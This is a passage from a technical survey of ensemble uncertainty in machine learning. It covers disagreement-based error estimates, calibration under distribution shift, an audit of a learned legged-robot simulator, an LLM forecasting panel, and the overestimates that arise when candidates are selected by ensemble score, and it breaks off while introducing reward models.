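ECE and the Brier score need correct labels, which are often missing for shifted data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement between two training runs, which can be measured without labels, can come close to the test error. They trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data, varying only the starting weights or the order of the examples. If each network errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the disagreement rate can range from 0, when the networks make identical mistakes, to $2\varepsilon$, when they never err on the same input. The test error was usually between 1.0 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, even for networks that were wrong on half of the inputs or more.

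The result is the classifier's counterpart of the spread–error relation. If the true label behaves like the label predicted by one more training run, a run differs from the truth as often as it differs from another run. The relation needs no correction for the number of ensemble members because it concerns the error of a single run, not the error of the ensemble's combined prediction.

Jiang and colleagues prove the equality under a weaker condition than exchangeability. Let $\bar{p}_k(x)$ be the fraction of all possible training runs that put input $x$ in class $k$. The ensemble has class-wise calibration if, for every class $k$ and every fraction $q$,

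$$P\big(Y=k\mid \bar{p}_k(X)=q\big)=q,$$

where $Y$ is the true label. When 90% of runs call a picture a cat, it has to be a cat 90% of the time. A still weaker version pools the classes and requires only that, for every $q$,

$$\frac{\sum_k P\big(Y=k,\ \bar{p}_k(X)=q\big)}{\sum_k P\big(\bar{p}_k(X)=q\big)}=q.$$

If either condition holds, the disagreement rate and the test error have the same expected value over training runs. The condition must hold on the data where the engineer measures the disagreement, so calibration on the training distribution isn't enough.

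The proof is short for two classes. On inputs that a fraction $q$ of runs label "cat", two random runs disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the ensemble is calibrated, a fraction $q$ of these inputs are cats, which a random run gets wrong with probability $1-q$. The other $1-q$ are not cats, and it gets those wrong with probability $q$. The total error rate is therefore also $2q(1-q)$, or 18% when $q$ is 0.9. Disagreement and error are equal at every $q$, so they are also equal when averaged over all inputs.

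Without calibration, the disagreement and error rates can differ by no more than the class-aggregated calibration error, which is the average violation of the pooled condition, summed over the classes. If two runs disagree on 8% of shifted inputs and each is wrong on 30%, the calibration error must be at least 0.22. Out of every 100 inputs, the two runs give 60 wrong answers in total. Between 8 and 16 of these are on the eight inputs where the runs disagree. The other 44 to 52 are on inputs where they agree, so the runs give the same wrong label on 22 to 26 inputs, about a quarter of those on which they agree. An engineer without labels who used the 8% disagreement rate as an estimate of the error would underestimate it almost fourfold.

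On familiar data, the gap between disagreement and error was much smaller. Jiang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on the same 10,000 pictures from different starting weights and measured a disagreement rate of 30.7% and a test error of 33.7%. For networks trained on separate sets of pictures, the disagreement rate was 35.4% and the test error 34.1%. Sharing the training data therefore made the networks agree slightly too much. The calibration error, which bounds the gap, was 0.098 for the networks with shared data, about three times the actual gap, so the bound is loose.

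They also tested the equality under distribution shift, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Networks trained on one style and tested on another often satisfied it approximately. For networks pre-trained on ImageNet, it clearly failed for only three combinations: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. Pre-trained networks often satisfied it better than networks trained from scratch, which was surprising because a common starting point might be expected to make networks agree too often.

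### What shift does to the condition

Using disagreement in place of labels requires knowing that the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, and checking this takes labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the method circular for this reason. Jiang and colleagues added the same caveat to the final version of their paper after seeing a draft of the note.

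Kirsch and Gal also show that the theorem's condition already assumes much of its conclusion. The expected test error is one minus the average of $\bar{p}_Y$, the fraction of runs that choose the true label. The expected disagreement rate is one minus the average of $\sum_k\bar{p}_k^2$, the chance that two runs choose the same label. The two rates are therefore equal whenever these averages are equal. Calibration at every $q$ guarantees this, but it can also happen when calibration errors at different values of $q$ cancel.

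The remaining option is to assume that an ensemble calibrated on familiar data stays calibrated on shifted data. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using shifted data from CINIC-10, which adds downsized ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. They started with the pictures on which the networks disagreed least, then gradually added those with more disagreement. All three calibration errors they measured, including ECE, rose with disagreement, even on the CIFAR-10 test pictures, and were markedly higher on CINIC-10. The bound is therefore weakest on shifted inputs with high disagreement, where an engineer most needs it.

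Unlike the bound, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off as Kirsch and Gal admitted more pictures. The test error rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, apart from a constant offset. A shortage of difficult pictures does not explain this, since each step on CINIC-10 added about 10,000. Disagreement could therefore still track changes in error after calibration had deteriorated, though the theorem does not explain why. An engineer would need to know the offset to convert disagreement into an error rate, but the labels used to find it would also give the error directly. Four hundred random labelled inputs are enough to measure an error rate of 30% with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points.

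Kirsch and Gal discuss an alternative by Garg and colleagues that also uses unlabelled data. The method sets a confidence threshold on familiar data so that the fraction of predictions below it matches the known error rate. It then estimates the error rate on new data as the fraction of predictions below the same threshold. Garg and colleagues found this more accurate than disagreement, but it also gets worse as the shift grows, because the threshold comes from familiar data.

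### Corrupted pictures and temperature scaling

The best-known evidence on ensembles under shift is older than this exchange. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran what they believed was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. They trained classifiers, including ten-member ensembles, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity.

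Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption grew more severe. The methods had similarly small calibration errors at low severity, but at high severity ensembles had the lowest calibration error and the highest accuracy. Adding members helped up to 50, the largest number tested, though five gave most of the benefit.

Ensembles did not always perform best. On handwritten digits, a Bayesian network trained by variational inference, an approximate method, had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test images but the best Brier score when the images were strongly rotated or shifted. When Ovadia and colleagues gave the digit classifiers pictures of letters, most methods classified them as digits with high confidence.

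One of the methods was temperature scaling, the standard correction for an overconfident classifier. A network computes a score $z_k$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by one number $T$ first:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A $T$ above one brings the probabilities closer together without changing which class is highest. The engineer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on a labelled validation set. Suppose a two-class network typically scores its chosen class 4 points above the other, which gives it a confidence of 98%. If it is right only 88% of the time on validation data, setting $T=2$ lowers its confidence to 88%.

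Suppose heavy corruption reduces accuracy to 60% while the scores stay as far apart as before. Confidence remains at 88%, 28 points too high, and $T$ would have to be about 10 to correct it. No one could have found that value from the validation data. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling worked well on unshifted and slightly corrupted pictures, but its calibration error rose significantly as the corruption became more severe. It still did better than an uncorrected network, while ensembles and dropout tended to do better than both.

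### Calibration under natural shifts

Results on artificially corrupted data do not always carry over to real changes in data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore used eight tasks with natural shifts. The tasks included mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains, wildlife photographs from different places, and drawings of objects that the networks had seen only in photographs. They trained 420 models and combined five ways of training with ten ways of correcting the probabilities afterwards.

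Ensembling improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data regardless of the correction used, so its advantage does not depend on artificial corruption. Networks fine-tuned from large pre-trained models were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, and ensembles of fine-tuned networks gave the best results overall.

The study also changes how an engineer should use temperature scaling and similar corrections. Ovadia and colleagues had treated temperature scaling and ensembling as alternatives. Roschewitz and colleagues combined them and found that correcting each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift than correcting the average. A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence. The highest probability in an average can't exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities, and it is lower whenever the members give different classes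 the highest probability. Averaging usually raises accuracy as well. An ensemble of calibrated members therefore tends to be underconfident on familiar data, so its accuracy can fall somewhat on shifted data before it becomes overconfident. A correction fitted to the average on familiar data would remove that margin.

This explanation fits another of their findings, that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. For single networks, the most effective step was to include a few pictures unrelated to the task, such as photographs of textures, when fitting the correction. For ensembles, doing so worsened the trade-off between familiar and shifted data, possibly because it lowered confidence that was already low enough.

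Roschewitz and colleagues note that earlier evidence conflicts on whether ensembling improves calibration. Rahaman and Thiery reported in 2021 that deep ensembles are not necessarily better calibrated than their members. Averaging may explain part of the conflict because it lowers confidence, which improves calibration when the members are overconfident but worsens it when they are already calibrated.

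### An ensemble that was too cautious

Saran and colleagues found an extreme case of underconfidence on data with no deliberate shift. They trained an ensemble of ten small networks to classify bone-marrow cells into four types. The input was each cell's gene activity, which another model had condensed into 20 numbers. The ensemble classified 99% of the test cells correctly, but its average confidence was 75%. Its ECE was 0.24, larger than the 0.206 that Zamyatin and colleagues found for a deep ensemble on heavily corrupted images.

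The members agreed on the labels but gave them very different probabilities, like the pair above with 0.99 and 0.51. Saran and colleagues attribute the underconfidence to these differences on cells that all ten members classified correctly. The disagreement rate between labels would then be low, like the error, while the variance and the entropy gap would be high. An engineer who looked only at the spread of the probabilities would wrongly conclude that the ensemble was unreliable.

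High disagreement did not help identify the few misclassified cells. Among the 10% of cells with the most disagreement, only 0.6% were misclassified, compared with 1.1% of all test cells, and 93% were activated CD4+ T cells. A Bayesian network trained on the same cells had an ECE of 0.004, so underconfidence was avoidable on this data. On DNA and RNA sequences, where the task and the networks were different, the same kind of ensemble was well calibrated, with ECEs between 0.016 and 0.034.

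Saran and colleagues also tested the ensemble on unseen donors by holding out all the cells from one sample at a time. Accuracy stayed between 98% and almost 100%, and disagreement was about as high as before. This shift was harmless, but the ensemble's confidence predicted its accuracy no better on the new donors than on the old ones.

### What disagreement adds to a single network's uncertainty

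Engineers expect the members of a deep ensemble to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether this disagreement contains anything that the members' own uncertainty does not. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as $U(p)=1-\sum_k p_k^2$, the chance that two labels drawn from its probabilities differ. The uncertainty of the ensemble then splits exactly into two parts:

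$$U(\bar{p})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}U(p_i)+\text{variance},$$

where the variance is the disagreement between members, summed over classes. For the pair with 0.99 and 0.01, the total is 0.50, of which 0.02 is the members' own uncertainty and 0.48 is disagreement.

If unfamiliarity itself causes disagreement, ensemble members should disagree more on shifted pictures than on familiar ones even when they are equally unsure of both. Abe and colleagues checked this with thirteen five-member ensembles, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The shifted data were newly collected pictures, CINIC-10 and corrupted pictures. As in earlier work, average disagreement was higher on shifted data. But at a given level of average member uncertainty, disagreement on familiar and shifted pictures was nearly identical. The differences were a few percentage points at most, or not statistically significant.

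Overall disagreement can rise simply because the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the variance is 0.02 on easy pictures and 0.10 on hard ones, in both the familiar and shifted sets. If 10% of familiar pictures and 40% of shifted pictures are hard, the average variance rises from 0.028 to 0.052. The members disagree more on the shifted set, but no more than they would on a familiar set with the same share of hard pictures.

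This counts against treating disagreement as a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty. High variance on a new picture may mean only that the picture is hard, which the members' own probabilities already indicate. Kirsch and Gal raise a related objection to the disagreement rate. The rate also equals test error for a single calibrated network if its labels are drawn at random from its own probabilities, so it estimates total uncertainty, including label noise.

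Abe and colleagues also compared ensembling with using a larger network. An ensemble of four copies of a small network had almost the same Brier score on CIFAR-10 as one wider network, and both improved on a single small network for largely the same images. The relation between performance on familiar data and performance on shifted data was the same for ensembles as for single networks. They accept that an ensemble is more accurate and better calibrated than its members, but claim that a sufficiently good single network can provide the same benefits.

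The case for ensembles depends partly on how hard it is to obtain a single network that matches an ensemble's accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues had already tried doubling the number of filters in their single networks, but on moderately and severely corrupted images the larger networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals. This is compatible with Abe and colleagues' result, because they chose larger networks that matched the ensemble's accuracy, and adding filters does not guarantee that. Roschewitz and colleagues' results give a practical reason to keep ensembles, whatever causes the improvement.

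The El Niño forecasts are a more direct counterexample, because disagreement stayed a better guide to growing error there than the members' own uncertainty. The two parts of total uncertainty can therefore move differently on some data, even though they moved together on Abe and colleagues' pictures. They might also move differently under larger shifts, since all of Abe and colleagues' test sets kept the original classes. When Saran and colleagues applied networks trained on human RNA to coronavirus genomes, the ensemble's median standard deviation rose from 0.002 to 0.15. But they did not hold the members' own uncertainty fixed, so harder inputs could explain this rise too.

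An engineer can repeat Abe and colleagues' comparison on new data without labels by grouping familiar and new inputs by the members' average uncertainty, then comparing the variance of the members' predictions on familiar and new inputs within each group. Higher variance on the new inputs would mean that disagreement reflects something that the members' own probabilities do not. Equal variance would not mean that the new data are safe, because variance does not measure errors that all members share.

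## Ranking errors and sizing them

An ensemble's spread can show which predictions are likely to be worse than others and how large their errors are likely to be. A spread can be reliable for either purpose while being unreliable for the other.

Suppose an ensemble forecasts the temperature at five stations. The table gives its errors and three versions of its spread: the original, the original multiplied by 0.1, and a constant equal to the ensemble's RMSE. The table omits the small correction for ensemble size.

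| Station | Error (°C) | Original spread | Spread × 0.1 | Constant spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 2.9 |
| C | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| D | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 2.9 |
| E | 5.2 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 2.9 |
| Errors within one spread | | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Errors within two spreads | | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Rank correlation with error | | 1 | 1 | undefined |

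For the rank correlation (Spearman's), let $d_i$ be the difference between station $i$'s position by spread and its position by error. With $N$ stations and no ties,

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

Multiplying every spread by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the ranking stays perfect even when every error falls far outside its interval. The constant spread has coverage as good as the original's, but it is the same at stations A and E, so it can't be used to rank them.

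Which fault matters depends on what the spreads are used for. A technician with time to check only two stations would choose D and E from either of the first two sets of spreads. A grower deciding whether to protect plants from frost needs to know how far the temperature could fall below the forecast, and the second set would be dangerously misleading for that purpose.

### Why a perfect ensemble can have a low correlation

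A low correlation between spread and error, which forecasters have long used to judge ensembles, is weak evidence of a fault. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, point out that even a perfect ensemble, which samples every source of error correctly, need not have a high correlation. They expect the correlation to be larger where the spread varies more from day to day. In operational forecasts from the American weather service, they found that the strength of the relationship differed from place to place and was related to how much the spread varied.

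A short calculation shows how low the correlation can be. Suppose a large, perfect ensemble has spread $s$ at each input, and the error there is $e=sz$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian draw independent of $s$. If $c$ is the standard deviation of the spread divided by its mean, the ordinary correlation between the spread and the absolute error is

$$\operatorname{corr}(s,|e|)=\frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}\;c}{\sqrt{1+c^2-2/\pi}}.$$

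When an ensemble's spread is correct and typically varies by 20% around its mean, its correlation with the size of the error is only 0.25. The correlation rises to 0.51 for 50% variation and can never exceed 0.80, because even a correct spread predicts only the typical size of an error, not the size of each individual error. Mehdi and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.229 for interatomic potentials, which could therefore come from a sound ensemble whose spread hardly varied between molecules.

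Whitaker and Loughe also suggest that spread is most useful when it is much larger or smaller than usual for a location. A spread near its usual value implies an error of about the usual size, which a forecaster could have guessed from past errors. Extreme spreads are rare, so deciding what counts as extreme at one location takes a long record.

A better test than a correlation is to group predictions by spread and compare each group's RMSE with the RMSE its spread implies. In a perfect ensemble the two match in every group, however low the correlation is. In the invented example with spreads multiplied by 0.1, the RMSE would rise from group to group but would always be about ten times the implied value.

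### The Robotic World Model

A learned simulator of a walking robot ranks its errors well but misjudges their size. The Robotic World Model, by Li, Krause and Hutter, predicts the motion of a four-legged robot called ANYmal D so that engineers can train a walking controller inside the model. It takes the last 32 states and joint commands and predicts the next state, a set of 45 numbers such as the speed of the body and the angle of each joint. It then uses its own predictions as input for the next ones, at 50 steps per simulated second. Controller training typically uses simulated runs of 100 steps, or two seconds. A follow-up version has five output heads on one shared trunk. It treats disagreement between the heads as a sign of unreliable predictions and penalises those predictions during training.

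Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher, examined this system in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* and extended the work in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*. He had the released code, one trained checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) and one recording of ten 20-second episodes from a physics simulator, which contains one trotting gait on flat ground. Before training anything, Singh rebuilt the model and confirmed that its outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code.

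He then compared the released checkpoint with two kinds of ensemble of his own, one with the same shared trunk and one made up of five complete models trained separately. The table gives their one-step-ahead results, with 95% intervals for the first measure.

| Ensemble | Independent trajectories | Squared error ÷ predicted | Mean absolute error ÷ mean spread | Rescaling factor | Coverage, ±1 s.d. |
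|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released checkpoint | 20 | 174 (82 to 255) | 8.3 | 6.6 | 16% |
| Retrained, shared trunk | 4 | 7.6 (4.0 to 9.7) | 2.1 | 2.6 | 36% |
| Five separate models | 4 | 2.6 (1.6 to 2.9) | 1.4 | Not measured | 50% |
| Calibrated | | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 68% |

All three ensembles were overconfident even when they started from the robot's true state. Their squared-error ratios correspond to spread–error ratios of roughly 0.08, 0.4 and 0.6. The results for the retrained shared-trunk ensembles may understate their overconfidence. When Singh held out each of the ten episodes in turn, which gave him 20 trajectories, their mean absolute error was 3.8 times the mean spread instead of 2.1 times.

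### Three sizes for one shortfall

For the released checkpoint, the squared error of 174, the mean absolute error of 8.3 and the rescaling factor of 6.6 all describe the same predictions. Converted to the factor by which the spread is too small, they are $\sqrt{174}=13.2$, $8.3/0.80=10.4$ and 6.6. These factors still differ because a minority of very large misses raises the squared error most, the mean absolute error less and the rescaling factor least.

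For the retrained shared-trunk ensembles, the same conversions give 2.8, 2.6 and 2.6. Their shortfall therefore seems to have been more uniform, although this comparison is based on four trajectories.

### Does the ranking contain anything new?

The released checkpoint ranked its errors very well, even though its intervals were far too narrow. Over 100-step runs, the rank correlation between its disagreement and its total absolute error was 0.90, pooled over every step of all 20 trajectories. Intervals of one standard deviation covered only 4.6% of the true values in those runs.

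But errors tend to grow during any such run, so anything that rises with time will correlate with them, including a counter that numbers the steps. Disagreement ranked the errors better than the counter did at every horizon from eight steps on, although Singh had expected the two to do equally well. When he used all 20 trajectories, the same was true of his retrained ensembles on episodes they had not seen in training. An earlier test with only four trajectories had been inconclusive.

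A second readily available signal is the size of the change the model predicts from one step to the next. On 70 shorter runs, disagreement had an ordinary correlation of 0.68 with error at 100 steps, compared with 0.40 for the size of the predicted change. On 20 whole trajectories of 368 steps, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.47, but there were too few trajectories to tell whether that difference was real.

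Some runs are also harder than others. The average disagreement and average error of the 20 trajectories had a correlation of 0.88, and about half of the pooled covariance between disagreement and error came from such differences between runs. To find out whether disagreement says anything about a particular moment in a particular run, Singh removed both averages. For trajectory $j$ at step $t$, the adjusted spread is

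$$\tilde{s}_{jt}=s_{jt}-\bar{s}_{j}-\bar{s}_{t}+\bar{s},$$

where $\bar{s}_j$ is the average over that trajectory, $\bar{s}_t$ the average over all trajectories at that step, and $\bar{s}$ the overall average. After he adjusted the errors in the same way, the correlation over 368 steps was 0.42, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.58. Disagreement therefore does carry information about individual moments, though much less than the figure of 0.90 suggests. Over runs of 8 and 32 steps the intervals included zero.

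### The shortfall at one step

Nothing has accumulated after a single step, so the one-step shortfall must come from errors that the members share. The spread–error ratio implies a correlation between members' errors of above 0.99 for the released checkpoint, about 0.9 for the retrained shared-trunk ensembles and about 0.7 for the separate models. A calibrated ensemble would have a correlation of 0.5. In the released checkpoint, coverage was low across the 45 state numbers, and the five worst accounted for well under half of the shortfall.

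Noise in the robot's motion could in principle explain part of this, since no ensemble of mean predictions can include it. Each head does predict a noise variance, but that variance is useless here. During training the code draws a random sample from the head's predicted distribution and minimises the squared error of the sample. For a predicted mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected loss is

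$$E[(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon-y)^2]=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a standard Gaussian draw. The loss is smallest at $\sigma=0$ whatever the true noise is. Unlike the loss for deep ensembles, it has no term that penalises too low a variance.

Singh confirmed the problem on artificial data with known noise, where the head's estimate was 22 times too small. When he switched to a likelihood loss, the typical estimate was within about 2% of the true level. On the robot data, the released checkpoint's predicted standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than its one-step error. The developers had taken the low value as a sign that the environment contains little noise. That may be true of a recording made in a physics simulator, but the low value isn't evidence for it, because the predicted variance shrinks under any conditions.

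### The shared trunk

The members share a trunk, which holds 636,672 (89%) of the 714,164 parameters that each member uses to predict the state. If the trunk has lost information about how a foot is slipping, for example, no head can recover it, and the loss will not make the heads' predictions differ.

Singh estimated the effect of this sharing by comparing five separate models with the retrained shared-trunk ensembles. Over 100 steps, the mean absolute error was 10.5 times the spread for the shared-trunk ensembles and 5.2 times for the separate models, while coverage was 8% and 15%, respectively. The separate models' spread was 1.65 times as large, and their error was smaller by a factor of 1.23. On a logarithmic scale, the larger spread accounts for 71% of the improvement in the error-to-spread ratio.

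Even this probably overstates the effect of the shared trunk alone, because the separate models had 3.5 times as many parameters and saw the training examples in different orders. When Singh reduced their size to match, the gain was 1.8-fold, too small for that comparison to distinguish from noise. The ensemble was still very overconfident without the shared trunk, with a ratio of 5.2, whereas a calibrated ensemble would have a ratio of 0.80.

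### Spread that does not accumulate

The third cause is that the released evaluation code feeds every member the ensemble mean after each step. If $f_i$ is member $i$'s prediction rule and $\bar{x}_t$ the ensemble mean at step $t$, the members predict

$$x_{i,t+1}=f_i(\bar{x}_t).$$

Every step therefore erases the disagreement from the step before, whereas disagreement can build up if each member continues from its own prediction:

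$$x_{i,t+1}=f_i(x_{i,t}).$$

Suppose an ensemble predicts a robot's position, and its members overestimate each step's movement by 2 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 1 mm between members. After 100 steps, the ensemble mean is 200 mm off. If the members restart each step from the ensemble mean, their spread is still 1 mm. If each member follows its own predictions, their spread is 100 mm, which is still only half the error because the members share the average overestimate.

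The robot simulator gave similar results. When Singh let each head of the released checkpoint follow its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. This closed 75% of the gap between error and spread on a logarithmic scale (interval 69% to 82%). The CRPS and negative log-likelihood also improved, so the change did more than widen the intervals.

Coverage was higher still for ensembles without a shared trunk. Five separate models, each following its own predictions, reached 60% on the four held-out trajectories. Ensembles of three separate models reached 48% on all 20 trajectories. Together, the two repairs remove much of the overconfidence, but coverage in the larger test was still 20 points short.

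### How far the robot results reach

The long-run coverage of 4.6% shows that a user can't read this spread as an error bar for a whole run, but a one-step spread isn't meant to cover accumulated error. It is meant to reflect one-step error, and the one-step ratio of 174 shows that it fails to do so.

A shortfall in spread that grows during a run can also damage the ranking. The released checkpoint's spread needed multiplying by 6.6 at one step but by 31 over 100-step runs. If a one-step prediction has a spread of 0.2 and a prediction from a long run has a spread of 0.1, the one-step prediction looks less reliable. After multiplication, the spreads are 1.3 and 3.1, and the long-run prediction looks less reliable. Singh's rescaling test therefore used a separate multiplier for each horizon.

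There are also too few held-out trajectories to settle any comparison made on them. A trajectory needs 32 steps of history and 368 of forecast, so ten episodes contain only 20 that do not overlap, and two held-out episodes contain four. Even a difference with the same sign in all four would occur by chance with probability $2/2^4$, or one in eight.

Nobody outside the original team knows which data trained the released checkpoint, so it may have been tested on episodes it had already seen. For the retrained ensembles, testing on training episodes made no clear difference to the ratio of error to spread at one step, but made it about 35% smaller at 100 steps. If the released checkpoint did train on the test episodes, its long-run calibration on new ones could be even worse.

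Singh trained no controllers in the first study, so it could not show what harm the wrong scale does in practice. In the later audit he trained controllers inside 33 simulators but did not repeat this with a calibrated spread, so it is still unknown whether better calibration would change which controllers walk. All the results come from one robot and one gait, and he did not test the released training procedure, which follows one randomly assigned ensemble member in each simulated environment.

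### Ranking away from the training data

The robot recording contains no unfamiliar terrain or unusual commands, so the correlation of 0.90 doesn't show that the ranking holds under a larger shift. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested this with models that predict a compressed internal description of the future instead of a picture. Five of the models, from a family called PreJEPA, predicted the motion of a simulated running cheetah using the same frozen image network but separately trained predictors.

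The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a controller trained for the task and so resembled the training data. With random actions it was 0.027, and the interval included zero. Vakalis then varied the starting situation and the subsequent actions separately, each in four steps away from the familiar, and the ranking got worse in both cases.

One possible explanation is that the models' predictions drift back towards the training data. For different actions from the same starting point, the predicted futures were more alike than the real ones, and they moved towards the training data and away from the true trajectories. Members that all drift to the same familiar states would agree there. However, the evidence did not meet Vakalis's test for this explanation, which remains a conjecture. A correlation near zero could also arise if disagreement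 hardly varied among random actions, as Whitaker and Loughe's argument implies.

An obvious remedy is to also measure how unfamiliar an input is. In the PreJEPA models, an equal mixture of disagreement and distance from the training data ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone, by 0.024. Vakalis then applied the same mixture unchanged to two other model families.

| Models | Disagreement | Distance from training data | Mixture | Change from adding distance |
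|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, three runs | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 | −0.020 |
| LeWorldModel, three runs | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 | −0.028 |

The mixture was slightly but reliably worse in both families, so a correction that helps one kind of model may not help another. Disagreement alone remained informative in both, even though the tests included unfamiliar situations and actions. The collapse under random actions is therefore not a general rule. But these correlations cover both easy and hard conditions, and part of the ranking may come from differences between conditions, as in the robot runs. All the tests used the same simulated task.

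### When a simple baseline shows the same pattern

Even a ranking that holds on new data may show only which cases are hard for everyone. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, found this in a panel that forecasts returns of shares, currencies and other assets. The panel's seven investment perspectives, such as accounting risk and economic cycles, all run on versions of Google's Gemini models. He compared 928 of the panel's three-month forecasts, for 232 assets, with actual returns.

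He sorted the forecasts into four equal groups by the standard deviation of the seven predictions. For each group, he compared the panel's mean absolute error with that of a baseline that always predicts no change in price. The last column shows the size of the price movement implied by each asset's recent volatility. All figures are in percentage points.

| Disagreement | Panel's error | No-change error | Movement implied by past volatility |
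|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 | 14.31 |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 | 16.91 |
| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 | 21.21 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 | 30.03 |

Agreement among the panel's members mostly identified assets whose prices move less. The panel's error doubles from the lowest quarter of disagreement to the highest, but this alone overstates how well disagreement indicates the panel's reliability. The error of the no-change forecast, which uses nothing from the panel, more than doubles over the same range. The panel's advantage over this baseline was no clearer when its members agreed than when they disagreed.

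In the pooled data, past volatility, which anyone can calculate before asking the panel, was a better guide to error than disagreement. Keeping only the quarter of forecasts with the lowest disagreement reduced the average error from 15.15 to 10.31 points, while keeping the quarter with the lowest volatility reduced it to 7.97. This advantage almost disappears without the first of the four forecasting periods. When forecasts were ranked by disagreement divided by volatility, the quarter with the lowest ratio had an average error of 18.45 points, above the average for all forecasts, because high volatility makes the ratio small.

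Disagreement could still be a valid measure of risk, because a calibrated spread should be larger for volatile assets and would then also follow the no-change error. The comparison shows that disagreement added little to what was already available. The test was also hard to pass because the panel's forecasts were close to zero. The errors of the panel and the baseline can never differ by more than the size of the forecast, which was typically about three percentage points, while actual returns ranged from −52% to +206%.

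Ramdowar notes that the four periods overlap, that he chose the analyses after a first look at the data, and that he founded the company that develops the panel. Because he has a commercial reason to find the panel's agreement informative, his largely negative result is somewhat more credible.

He also tested whether agreement about direction predicted accuracy. When at least six of the seven perspectives agreed on whether a price would rise, fall or stay flat, the direction of the average forecast was right 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. The advantage disappeared when he used the majority's direction instead of the average's, which raised accuracy in the low-agreement cases to 54%. One large forecast can pull the average to the opposite side of zero from most of the panel. Apart from tied votes, the average and the majority disagreed on direction in 108 cases, all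 with low agreement.

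## When the shift comes from optimising against the ensemble

A program that generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest mean score selects partly for the ensemble's mistakes. The members' individual errors partly cancel in the mean, so a bad candidate is chosen mainly because of an error that all the members share, and their spread does not measure shared error.

Suppose five ensemble members score each of 1,000 candidates, and the candidate with the highest mean score wins. True quality and shared error are independent Gaussian draws, each with a standard deviation of 1, and each member adds an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The mean score then has a variance of $1+1+0.3^2/5=2.018$ and a standard deviation of 1.42. The highest of 1,000 standard Gaussian draws averages 3.24, so the winning score averages $3.24\times1.42=4.60$. The error in the mean score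 has a variance of 1.018, so on average it makes up $1.018/2.018$, or 50.4%, of the winning score, an overestimate of 2.32. The members' spread stays at 0.3 because the spread of Gaussian draws is independent of their mean.

| Candidates | Winner's mean score | True quality | Overestimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.19 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 3.56 | 1.77 | 1.80 | 0.3 |
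| 1,000 | 4.60 | 2.28 | 2.32 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.47 | 2.71 | 2.76 | 0.3 |

This ensemble is overconfident even without a search, with a spread–error ratio of 0.33. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates raises the RMSE from 1.01 to 2.44 and lowers the ratio to 0.13.

The result depends most on how much of the error the members share. A single member would overestimate its winner by 2.44, so averaging five barely helps. If the shared error had a standard deviation of 0.3 and the individual errors had one of 1, a single member would still overestimate its winner by 2.44, but the average of five would overestimate its winner by only 0.83.

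The example also assumes that the shared error is independent of quality, so scores vary more than quality does. An ideal predictor would give less extreme scores. Multiplying every score here by 0.5 would remove the average overestimate, but finding that number requires knowing the true quality of some similar candidates. Because quality and errors are both Gaussian in the example, the winner's quality keeps rising as the search widens. If errors had heavier tails than quality, the highest scores would come increasingly from errors, and the winner's quality could fall. The example also gives individual errors the same typical size for every candidate. If members disagreed more where their shared error was larger, the spread would give some warning.

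### Reward models

A reward model is a network that predicts human preferences, and engineers use its scores to train another model, usually a language model. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. If the answers get scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

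A member's predictions depend only on the differences between its scores for the same prompt, so it could add 10 to all of those scores without changing any prediction. Two members with identical preferences could therefore have a large but meaningless spread, unless something fixes the zero point of their scores.

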